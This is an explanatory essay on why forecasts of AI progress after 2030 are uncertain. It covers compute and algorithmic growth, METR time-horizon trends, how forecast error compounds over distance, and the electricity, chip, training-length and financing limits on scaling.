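# AI progress after 2030: why forecasts are so uncertain and how forecasters deal with it

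## What is being forecast, and why 2030 is the usual dividing line

Forecasts of AI progress are estimates of how fast artificial intelligence will improve, what it will be able to do by a given date, and what effects this will have. Most now concern general-purpose AI, which is software that learns patterns from very large collections of text, images and other data and can be used for many tasks, from writing computer code to summarising a contract. Many of these forecasts are fairly detailed up to about 2030 and much vaguer after that.

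A forecast of "AI progress" may be about the resources put into AI, AI systems' test scores, milestones such as human-level AI, or the effects on the economy. These are connected, but confidence about one does not justify confidence about the next.

### Four kinds of forecast

Inputs are the resources developers need: computing power, money, data, electricity and skilled researchers. They are the easiest of the four to forecast, because people can count chips and add up budgets. *AI in 2030*, a study that Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI, a research group specialising in such trends, starts from the fact that the computation behind leading models has grown four to five times a year since 2010. If that continues, the largest models of 2030 will take about 1,000 times as much computation as the largest at the time of writing, on clusters of chips costing some 200 billion dollars.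 Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that more than 30 countries support, cite forecasts of 125-fold growth by 2030. The two figures differ by a factor of eight, which is only a year and a half of growth at four times a year, so a later starting point or a slightly slower pace could account for the difference.

Measured capabilities are results on fixed tests, which researchers call benchmarks. Forecasters make heavy use of a measure called the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. According to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which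 the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, leading models had passed 16 hours at 50% success by September but managed only about three hours at 80%.

Forecasts of test scores are appealing because we can check them. The 80,000 Hours article predicted in August 2025 that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored so high on an even harder tier of the collection that the tier no longer separates good models from better ones.

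Test scores may not show how well AI does actual work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google showing that AI completes much shorter tasks in daily research than the test results suggest, and he finds that the gap is growing. If he is right, even an accurate forecast of test scores could mislead readers about what work AI will be able to do.

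Forecasters also predict when AI will reach certain milestones. The best known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost all cognitive work at least as well as people. Definitions vary, so the same person could reasonably give different dates for different versions. 80,000 Hours requires a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, while Epoch AI requires one that can do any cognitive task at the level of a skilled human. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a narrower milestone called the automated coder, which is AI that can take over an AI company's coding work.

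Epoch AI's study declines to derive a date for general intelligence from the growth of computing power. Existing benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI, and on some tasks scores had not yet begun to rise, so there was no trend to extend. Flat scores can start to rise quickly, and they give no indication of when that will happen. The study's example was proving a substantial new theorem without human help. By September 2026, 80,000 Hours reports, OpenAI was claiming that an internal model had solved more than 100 open mathematical problems.

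Economic effects, which include revenue, productivity, jobs and the pace of scientific discovery, are the furthest removed from the inputs, and they depend on what companies, regulators and customers do with the technology. For example, Epoch AI notes that the drugs regulators will approve by 2030 are already in development, however good AI becomes in the meantime. Gains on one task are also limited by the work that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes a software engineer ten times faster at coding, and coding fills half of the working week, the other half still takes as long as before. The week's work then takes 55% of a week, and output rises to about 1.8 times its previous level. A forecaster could be right about the tenfold gain and still badly overestimate its effect on output.

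### Training compute, algorithmic progress and effective compute

In AI, "compute" means computing power. Training compute is the total computation used to train one model, and it measures the size of the training run. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer.

Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, according to the rounded figures that 80,000 Hours uses. Most of that comes from spending, which has grown 2.5 times a year. Faster chips contribute a factor of about 1.3, and a better fit between chips and AI work contributes another 1.3. Multiplying the three gives 4.2.

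Researchers also keep finding methods that reach the same performance with less computation, which is called algorithmic progress. If a developer needs only a third of the computation this year to match last year's model, a given amount of computation now achieves what three times as much did last year.

Effective compute puts the two together. It is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some chosen date. Take a company that trained a model last year. This year it spends four times as much computation, and its methods make each operation count three times as much:

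4 × 3 = 12

The new model is about as good as one trained with last year's methods and 12 times the computation. If both rates hold for a second year, effective compute reaches 144 times the starting level, although the chips perform only 16 times as many operations.

The fourfold growth in training compute is much better established than the threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. Analysts can estimate training compute from chips and running time, but they have to infer algorithmic progress by comparing models that differ in many ways. Bengio and colleagues give a range of two to six times a year for future gains in efficiency. If training compute grows fourfold, that range means effective compute would be 8 to 24 times higher after a year. The two factors are also linked, because researchers need computing power to try out new methods. Slower growth in computing power would therefore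 probably slow algorithmic progress too.

### How developers make a current model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is made of many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength. Developers run examples through the network and adjust the weights whenever the output is wrong, rather than writing rules into it.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the network to predict missing or following words in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge and a good command of language but is not yet very useful.

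Next comes further training, and since 2024 the most important form of it has been reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. It works like this:

- The developer gives the model a problem with an answer that a computer can verify, such as a mathematics puzzle or a piece of code that must pass a test.
- The model writes out a chain of reasoning and an answer.
- If the answer is right, the training program adjusts the weights to make that kind of reasoning more likely.
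- The process repeats over a very large number of problems.

Early attempts at this kind of training failed because the models made so many mistakes that they hardly ever reached a right answer, which left almost nothing to reinforce. Once base models were reliable enough, performance improved quickly. On a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer, GPT-4 did little better than guessing in 2023, while OpenAI's o1, which was trained this way, reached 70% in 2024. Correct solutions can also be used to train the next model. In 2024 this kind of training used a tiny share of total training compute, so it could expand very quickly. According to 80,000 Hours, it now uses the majority, so from here it can grow only about as fast as the total.

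Developers can also apply more computation when someone uses the finished model. A model tends to do better on hard questions when it writes out a longer chain of reasoning, or tries a problem many times and compares the answers. OpenAI estimated that its models produced more than 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) while working on one famous mathematical problem.

The last ingredient is agent software, which connects the model to a memory and to tools such as a web browser, and runs it in a loop of planning, acting, checking the result and revising the plan. Reliability matters a lot in such a loop. If an agent gets each step of a 20-step task right 90% of the time, it finishes the whole task about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 82% of the time. A modest improvement in the model can therefore make a useless agent useful, which is one reason practical abilities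 sometimes seem to appear suddenly.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the time-horizon measurements of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). They do much worse at work that calls for judgement. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Inside OpenAI, agents now complete on their own an estimated 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight. But the company's own figures in *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) vary widely by type of work,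 with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its capability index. Factual recall is still unreliable. On one test that penalises invented answers, the best result was 54 on a scale from −100 to +100 (Tom's Hardware, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026). Models also learn little from experience. A July 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* found no improvement over 30 playthroughs of a board game, with scores far below those of expert players.

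### Why 2030

Forecasters stop at 2030 mainly because they can already see part of what companies are building for the years before it. A data centre needs chips, buildings and a power supply, and companies have to commit to all of these well before anyone trains a model there. This lead time, from the decision to build to the first use, lets forecasters look at orders and construction sites where they would otherwise have to guess. AI companies have announced data-centre investments of more than 100 billion dollars. 80,000 Hours estimates that the clusters Google, Microsoft, Meta and others are paying for now could train a model in 2028 with 100 times the computation of GPT-4.

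Forecasters have much less evidence about the years after 2030. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions of dollars, which no one has committed, and investors will probably provide the money only if AI earns revenue on a similar scale. That will depend on how good the models of 2028 and 2029 are. A shortage of chip factories or power plants may also limit growth.

Research progress is even harder to forecast. Forecasters looking ahead to 2028 can rely on methods that developers already use and know how to expand, but for 2035 they have to make assumptions about methods that nobody has invented. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks took off just as many observers thought progress was stalling. Researchers are now looking for ways to let models learn from less data or keep learning after training. They may succeed next year or in fifteen years, and forecasters can't use order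 books to estimate when.

Forecasts for the years before 2030 are also uncertain. Epoch AI expects the trends in computing power, investment, data and electricity to continue until then, but it names several things that could break them: a change of mood among investors, strict regulation, a shortage of chips or power, or AI that takes over much of AI research. Bengio and colleagues set out scenarios for 2030 that range from stagnation to acceleration. They report little agreement among experts on which is most likely, and describe the period after 2030 as even harder to forecast. 2030 is also a round number, and uncertainty grows gradually from around 2028, when firm commitments start to become fewer.

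80,000 Hours makes a stronger claim about these years: "The moment of truth will be around 2028–2032." It argues that progress has depended on very fast growth in computing power and in the number of researchers, and that neither can keep growing at its present pace much beyond 2030. If by then AI brings in enough revenue to fund its own expansion, or does enough of the research to make up for the shortage of people, progress will continue or speed up. Otherwise progress will slow, and the chance of reaching AGI in any given year will fall.

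This claim depends on the inputs slowing down at roughly the expected date, and on progress following them closely enough for the slowdown to show. It also treats the outcome as roughly binary, which 80,000 Hours admits is a simplification. Even on its own account, progress would slow gradually, and AI that was already close to automating research in 2030 could still get there a few years later.

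## How forecast error grows with distance

A forecast that extends a growth trend becomes less reliable further into the future, even if the growth never slows. Suppose some measure of AI triples every year, but a forecaster assumes it grows by a factor of 2.5. The forecast for next year will be about 17% too low. The forecast for ten years ahead will be too low by a factor of about six, because the error compounds every year.

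A misjudged growth rate is only one source of error. Growth also varies from year to year, so one unusual year can spoil a forecast even if the forecaster knows the average rate exactly. The average rate may itself change, for example when developers find a better way to train models. Statisticians can calculate how fast the errors from yearly variation and from a misjudged rate will grow. A change in the trend is much harder to allow for, because the earlier data may contain no sign of it.

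### The error formula

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out this calculation and tested it on the past costs of 53 technologies. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift: each year it moves by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so if one leaves solar panels more expensive than expected, the next forecast starts from that higher price, and the price has no tendency to return to the old trend line.

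To make a forecast, they take the average of the last m yearly changes and assume that it will continue for T years. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, estimated from the same m changes, then for any m above 3:

average of (error ÷ K)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (T + T²/m)

The first T in the second bracket comes from the shocks. Each year adds another shock, so the variance they cause grows in proportion to the distance. The T²/m comes from estimating the drift as the average of m changes, which has a variance of K²/m. Extending that estimate over T years multiplies its error by T and its variance by T², which gives T²/m in units of K². The fraction in front accounts for the forecaster also having to estimate K. It is the same for every distance and approaches 1 as the record gets longer.

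With five past changes, the second bracket is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 30 for one ten years ahead. The typical error grows with the square root of this number, so it is five times as large at ten years as at one. Because the errors are in logarithms, a typical miss by a factor of 1.5 after one year becomes a factor of 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6, after ten.

The shocks and the misjudged drift contribute equally to the error when T equals m. Beyond that distance, the misjudged drift contributes more, and only a longer record helps much. Farmer and Lafond's estimate of the drift depends only on the first and last costs in the window, so taking monthly measurements doesn't improve an estimate based on three years of data. Many AI forecasts for 2035 have this problem because they extend trends that are only two or three years old.

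For the test, Farmer and Lafond went back to each possible starting year, fitted the trend to the five yearly changes before it, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs. Most of the technologies are chemicals, but the set also includes transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected because the shocks weren't independent. A year of fast improvement tended to follow another. Once they added a term for this, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well.

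Farmer and Lafond used the extended formula to forecast the price of solar panels, which had fallen by about 10% a year, with 33 yearly changes on record. The typical error was about 16% one year ahead and a factor of two ten years ahead. Their central forecast was a fall of more than 80% between 2013 and 2030, but they still gave a 5% chance that the price wouldn't fall at all.

AI is a harder case. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with its cost falling by more than half each year, and its yearly shocks were more than five times as large as those of solar panels. METR's time horizon more than triples each year even at the slower of its commonly quoted rates, which is faster than any technology they tested. It also measures capability, while they tested only costs.

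The study also left out 13 of its original 66 technologies because their improvement wasn't statistically significant, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. The results therefore show how well trends continue among technologies that improved over the whole record, and a forecaster in the middle of a boom can't yet know whether AI will be one of them.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared simple trend extrapolation with Wright's law, which predicts cost from a possible driver of the improvement, the total quantity produced so far. Wright's law did only slightly better. When one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

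### Doubling every four months or every seven

The doubling time of METR's time horizon depends a lot on which models and tasks the analyst includes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated it at about seven months since 2019 and noted that growth may have accelerated since 2024. In January 2026, METR switched to a larger set of tasks (METR, 2026). For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days. The switch lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models hadn't changed.

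A range of four to seven months is therefore quite modest. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours at the end of April 2026 and uses a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Date | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | 128 hours | 52 hours | 2.4 |
| End of 2030 | 262,000 hours (131 working years) | 4,100 hours (2 working years) | 64 |
| End of 2035 | 8.6 billion hours | 1.6 million hours | 5,500 |

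The last row isn't a serious prediction, because the measure would stop being useful long before 2035 on either assumption. METR requires a task to be one coherent piece of work that can't simply be split up, and says that a thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task. It is hard to think of a single such task that would take someone 800 working years, let alone four million.

The forecast date of a milestone is less sensitive to the doubling time than the forecast level in a given year is. Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year requires seven doublings. AI gets there in August 2028 if each doubling takes four months, and in May 2030 if each takes seven. These dates are only 21 months apart, though the same doubling times give levels that differ 64-fold at the end of 2030. The gap in dates grows with the number of doublings. For tasks that take 100 working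 years, the two dates are November 2030 and April 2034.

The starting value is also uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data file, lists a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The top of that interval is 11 times the bottom, a gap that takes 14 months of progress to cover even at the faster rate.

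The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records another correction on 3 March 2026. Fixing a mistake in the regularisation, which keeps a fitted curve from following chance variations too closely, lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because too few are long enough to show where the strongest models start to fail.

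METR's November 2026 update put recent models at about 40 hours, or a working week. Starting from 16 hours at the end of April, a four-month doubling time gives 49 hours by the middle of November, and a seven-month doubling time gives 30. The new measurement falls between the two, and the confidence intervals are wide enough that it fits both. Half a year of new data therefore can't distinguish between the two rates, even though they lead to a 5,500-fold difference by 2035.

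### Changes in the trend

All of this assumes a constant underlying growth rate. Farmer and Lafond point out that if the rate varies over time, squared errors can grow even faster than the square of the distance.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined whether AI's rate of improvement had already changed. Its main measure was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Because models are tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, Epoch AI can work out which benchmarks are harder and place all the models on one scale, including those for which the older benchmarks are too easy. The scale is set arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful, according to the website Globaia.

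The study also used the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models get five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. For each of the four measures, it compared eight curves. The slowest-growing was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Their main comparison used predictions six months ahead.

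On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023. Two lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML, the fourth measure, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

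Several other accelerating curves fitted each measure nearly as well. Curves that give similar predictions for the next six months can be very far apart in ten years, and one of the eight goes to infinity. The data don't rule out a slowdown either. METR says it has seen no sign of growth in the time horizon levelling off, but that this is weak evidence about a ceiling because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential. Tiny differences in the data can therefore produce very different estimates of where the curve flattens.

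The top score on the Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI, which advises caution about its estimates for models from before 2023. Growth may have accelerated again since then. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and looked at models the company hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Globaia reports that this is a change from about 15 points a year to about 29.

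One year of faster growth has at least two possible explanations. If it was a single jump and progress returns to its earlier pace, Anthropic's models will stay about 14 points above the old trend on Epoch's index. If the pace has permanently doubled, they will be 70 points above it by October 2030. For comparison, GPT-4 in March 2023 and the leading model of November 2026 are 52 points apart. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump was a defensible reading of the public models but that the unreleased ones rule it out. Others quoted by Globaia think the data still fit both explanations.

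Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's own doubts. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration. When METR included other companies' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times, according to Globaia. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

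### How earlier AI extrapolations turned out

There are few old forecasts of AI trends to check, but some recent ones have already failed. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Extrapolating from there with the seven-month doubling time would have given about six hours for spring 2026, but the measured figure was roughly 17 hours, nearly three times as much. Part of the difference may come from METR's change of tasks, and 17 hours is just above the range in which METR trusts its measurements. Still, a four-month doubling time would have given almost 15 hours.

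*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a similar miss. The Think Fast research project measured the time horizon of models that have to answer without first writing out their reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, it forecast that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Months later, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model failed too few of the tasks to show precisely where its limit was.

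The clearest case is the FrontierMath forecast Benjamin Todd made for 80,000 Hours in August 2025. He predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026, only 16 months ahead, which was far too low. GPT-6 Astra reached 97%, the score he predicted for 2030, more than three years early.

Some of that comes from how test scores work. In the statistical model behind Epoch's mathematics index, an AI model's chance of answering a question rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability increases. When many questions have similar difficulty, a moderate gain in ability can raise the score from a third to nearly full marks, so a forecaster who is slightly wrong about ability can be very wrong about the score. This can't explain the other misses, because the time horizon has no upper limit.

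All three forecasts were too low. But they cover the same few years of fast improvement, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and they don't show that trend forecasts of AI are generally too cautious. In Farmer and Lafond's much larger test, actual progress was slightly slower than the trend at long distances, although the bias was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead.

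### From a test result to a milestone

Even if a forecaster knew the 50% time horizon for every year until 2035, the date when AI could do a particular job would still be uncertain, partly because most jobs require succeeding more than half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success but about 70 minutes at 80%, a tenfold gap. For GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, the gap was a little over fivefold.

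Suppose the 80% horizon stays five to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. AI would then complete year-long tasks 80% of the time between June and October 2029 if the horizon doubles every four months, or between October 2031 and May 2032 if it doubles every seven months. The first range is about a year later than the corresponding date for 50% success, and the second is up to two years later.

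The 80% figures are sensitive to the choice of tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave that model an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's old tasks. On the new tasks it was 49 minutes, while the 50% horizon barely changed. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort it. If the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 kept the same shape up to 99%, its 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds. That estimate is far too rough to rely on, but it illustrates how much the horizon can depend on the required success rate.

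A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to its horizon. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company can make good use of such a model if it can tell in advance which tasks belong to which group. Otherwise, someone has to check all the work.

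METR's tasks are also much tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, the instructions are clear, and a program can score the result. The people METR timed had no background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone familiar with the work might need much less. AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. METR's *Notes* report that, on a popular programming benchmark, the people who maintain the software would not have accepted about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests.

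METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If AI's horizon in some occupation is 100 times shorter than on METR's tests but grows at the same rate, AI will reach any given horizon in that occupation a little over two years later than on the tests if horizons double every four months, and almost four years later if they double every seven. METR's follow-up work found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels, which supports the assumption of similar growth. But Naam's comparison with data from inside AI companies suggests that the gap between tests and daily work is widening. If he is right, the lag will get longer each year, by an amount that can't be determined from benchmark forecasts.

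Some of the uncertainty comes from the definition of the milestone. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick tried Anthropic's newest model and asked whether it was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He concluded that it was "almost" AGI in this limited sense, but still had important weaknesses within many tasks. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs.

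## Why growth in computing power may slow around 2030

Most extrapolations of AI progress assume that computing power will keep growing about as fast as it has in recent years. That growth requires money, chips, electricity and time for construction, and a shortage of any of these would slow it.

A developer can increase the training compute of its next model by spending more, buying better chips, giving the model a larger share of its chips, or training it for longer. Spending and chip quality can keep rising for a long time. But a model can't use more than all of a company's chips, and if training took years, the model would be out of date before it was finished. Once developers reach these limits, training compute can grow only as fast as the total supply of computing power.

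The supply of AI chips has been growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that training compute would grow four to five times each year, while the total computing power of the world's installed AI chips would grow 2.3 times each year. The largest runs used only about 2.5% of installed capacity in 2025, so they had plenty of room to grow. But if both rates continued, a single run would need a quarter of the world's AI chips by early 2029. Several companies compete for those chips and also need them to serve customers.

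### What Epoch AI considered possible by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that would be technically possible in 2030 if companies were willing to pay for it. Its researchers calculated the separate limits set by electricity, chips, training data and latency, which is the unavoidable delay in moving data through a model and between chips. They assumed that a run lasts two to nine months and that one company can get only 10% to 40% of the available power or chips. They estimated that the largest possible run would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4. Training runs would also reach that size by 2030 if their compute kept growing fourfold a year.

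The table leaves out training data, which had the widest range of the four. Its chip figures are in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time.

| Constraint | Supply for one company's run in 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, single site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity, network of US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
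| Latency | not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

For electricity, the researchers started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Including cooling and other equipment, these needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times as large, but the researchers expected chips to use a quarter of the energy per operation, less precise arithmetic to halve that again, and runs to last three times as long:

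4 × 2 × 3 = 24

Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives about 200 times the power of the Llama run, or roughly 6 GW. That is more than New York City's average power use, based on a comparison in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

They then estimated how much power a company could get. US data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW, which would reach 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Ordinary internet and cloud services would take 60 GW of that and leave 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company had a third of the AI capacity and used 80% of its share for one training run, the run would have about 8 GW, spread over many sites.

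Companies can also pay for new power plants. Epoch AI estimated that building and running enough gas plants would add about 40% to the cost of the chips in 2030. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build. Extra money helps much less with delays in new transmission lines, which take about ten years, and in grid connections, for which new US plants had recently waited five years on average.

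The chip estimate depended mainly on packaging and memory. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Nvidia's processors and joins them to stacks of fast memory in a single package. Epoch AI expected production to grow by 30% to 100% a year. Its central estimate was that 100 million H100 equivalents would be available for one training run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It thought that electricity would probably run short first, but that power companies could expand more easily than chipmakers.

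Latency only becomes a serious problem after 2030. A neural network processes data one layer at a time, and each layer takes a minimum time however many chips share the work. Training also has to finish one batch of data before it can adjust the weights and start the next. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, so beyond some size a run can't finish within nine months even with unlimited chips. If training runs kept growing fourfold a year from 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, they would reach Epoch AI's estimated limit between 2032 and 2034. Larger batches or different connections between chips might raise this limit.

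Construction has so far been faster than the more cautious assumptions in these studies. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the data centres OpenAI uses grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. The world's total AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, while *AI in 2030* projected 2.3-fold annual growth.

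### How long a training run can last

Longer training runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of the largest language models has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. But a company that trains for too long will fall behind a competitor that starts later with better chips and methods. At recent rates of improvement, the longest worthwhile run is about nine months. On the current trend, runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and developers didn't compensate with more chips, training compute would grow slightly less than threefold a year instead of fourfold.

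Developers may have already stopped lengthening their training runs. *AI in 2030* mentions reports that training of the leading models has settled at around two months, slightly less than Llama 3.1 405B took. Without the threefold increase in length that the 2024 study assumed, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 17 GW instead of 6. This is roughly consistent with *AI in 2030*, which extrapolates the growth in power demand directly and gets about 10 GW for a run half that size.

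### Longer waits between investments

Neither study was meant to settle whether investors would keep paying for more computing power. Edelman and Ho, writing for Epoch AI in September 2025, argued that they would, but in steps. Increasing a company's computing power a thousandfold at once could waste hundreds of billions of dollars if the returns disappoint. Investors are more likely to pay for a tenfold increase, wait until the new capacity is earning money, and then decide about the next. The waits get longer as the steps get bigger, because the company has to build things that take more time.

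| Investment in computing power | What limits the company | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
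| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of computing power at the time, growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, which moves the date to around 2035. The delay is about five years because the extra lead time accumulates from one round of investment to the next. If it were added only once, the delay would be about two years, since a trillion dollars is less than two tenfold increases from $15 billion.

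The article is not entirely consistent about the size of the effect. Near the end, it treats each tenfold increase as adding 8 months and calls 4 months plausible, but its own table fits a year better. If the total delay shrinks in proportion, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2033 with 8 months per tenfold increase and in late 2031 with 4.

Edelman and Ho also give several reasons why they might be wrong. Better tests could show investors what a model will earn before anyone deploys it. Companies could apply for permits before they have the money, or build faster, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Governments could pay for a crash programme, and AI or robots might eventually speed up construction. Their argument applies to a company's total computing power, so training runs could grow fivefold a year for another year or two if companies used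 a larger share of their chips for training.

Investors have so far been bolder than the argument suggests. In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of computing infrastructure, although its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project, and lenders agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue grew sharply. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for chips that Google designed. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders would also be repaid last. Google has given similar support for the data centres.

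The lenders are releasing the chip money in about 16 stages, but each stage depends on equipment arriving, not on returns from the previous one. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in computing power. This is less certain beyond the next few years, because the loans rely on companies with much stronger finances than Anthropic's. A trillion-dollar cluster financed the same way would need guarantees almost 30 times as large as Broadcom's.

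### If spending stops rising

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov calculated how much growth in training compute would slow if companies stopped increasing their budgets. He compared the roughly 24,000 chips OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips planned for its site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Computing power rises about 160-fold over those four years, or 3.55 times a year. Price-performance improves about 1.4 times a year, and higher spending accounts for the rest of the growth. If budgets stayed flat, computing power would therefore grow only about 1.4 times a year.

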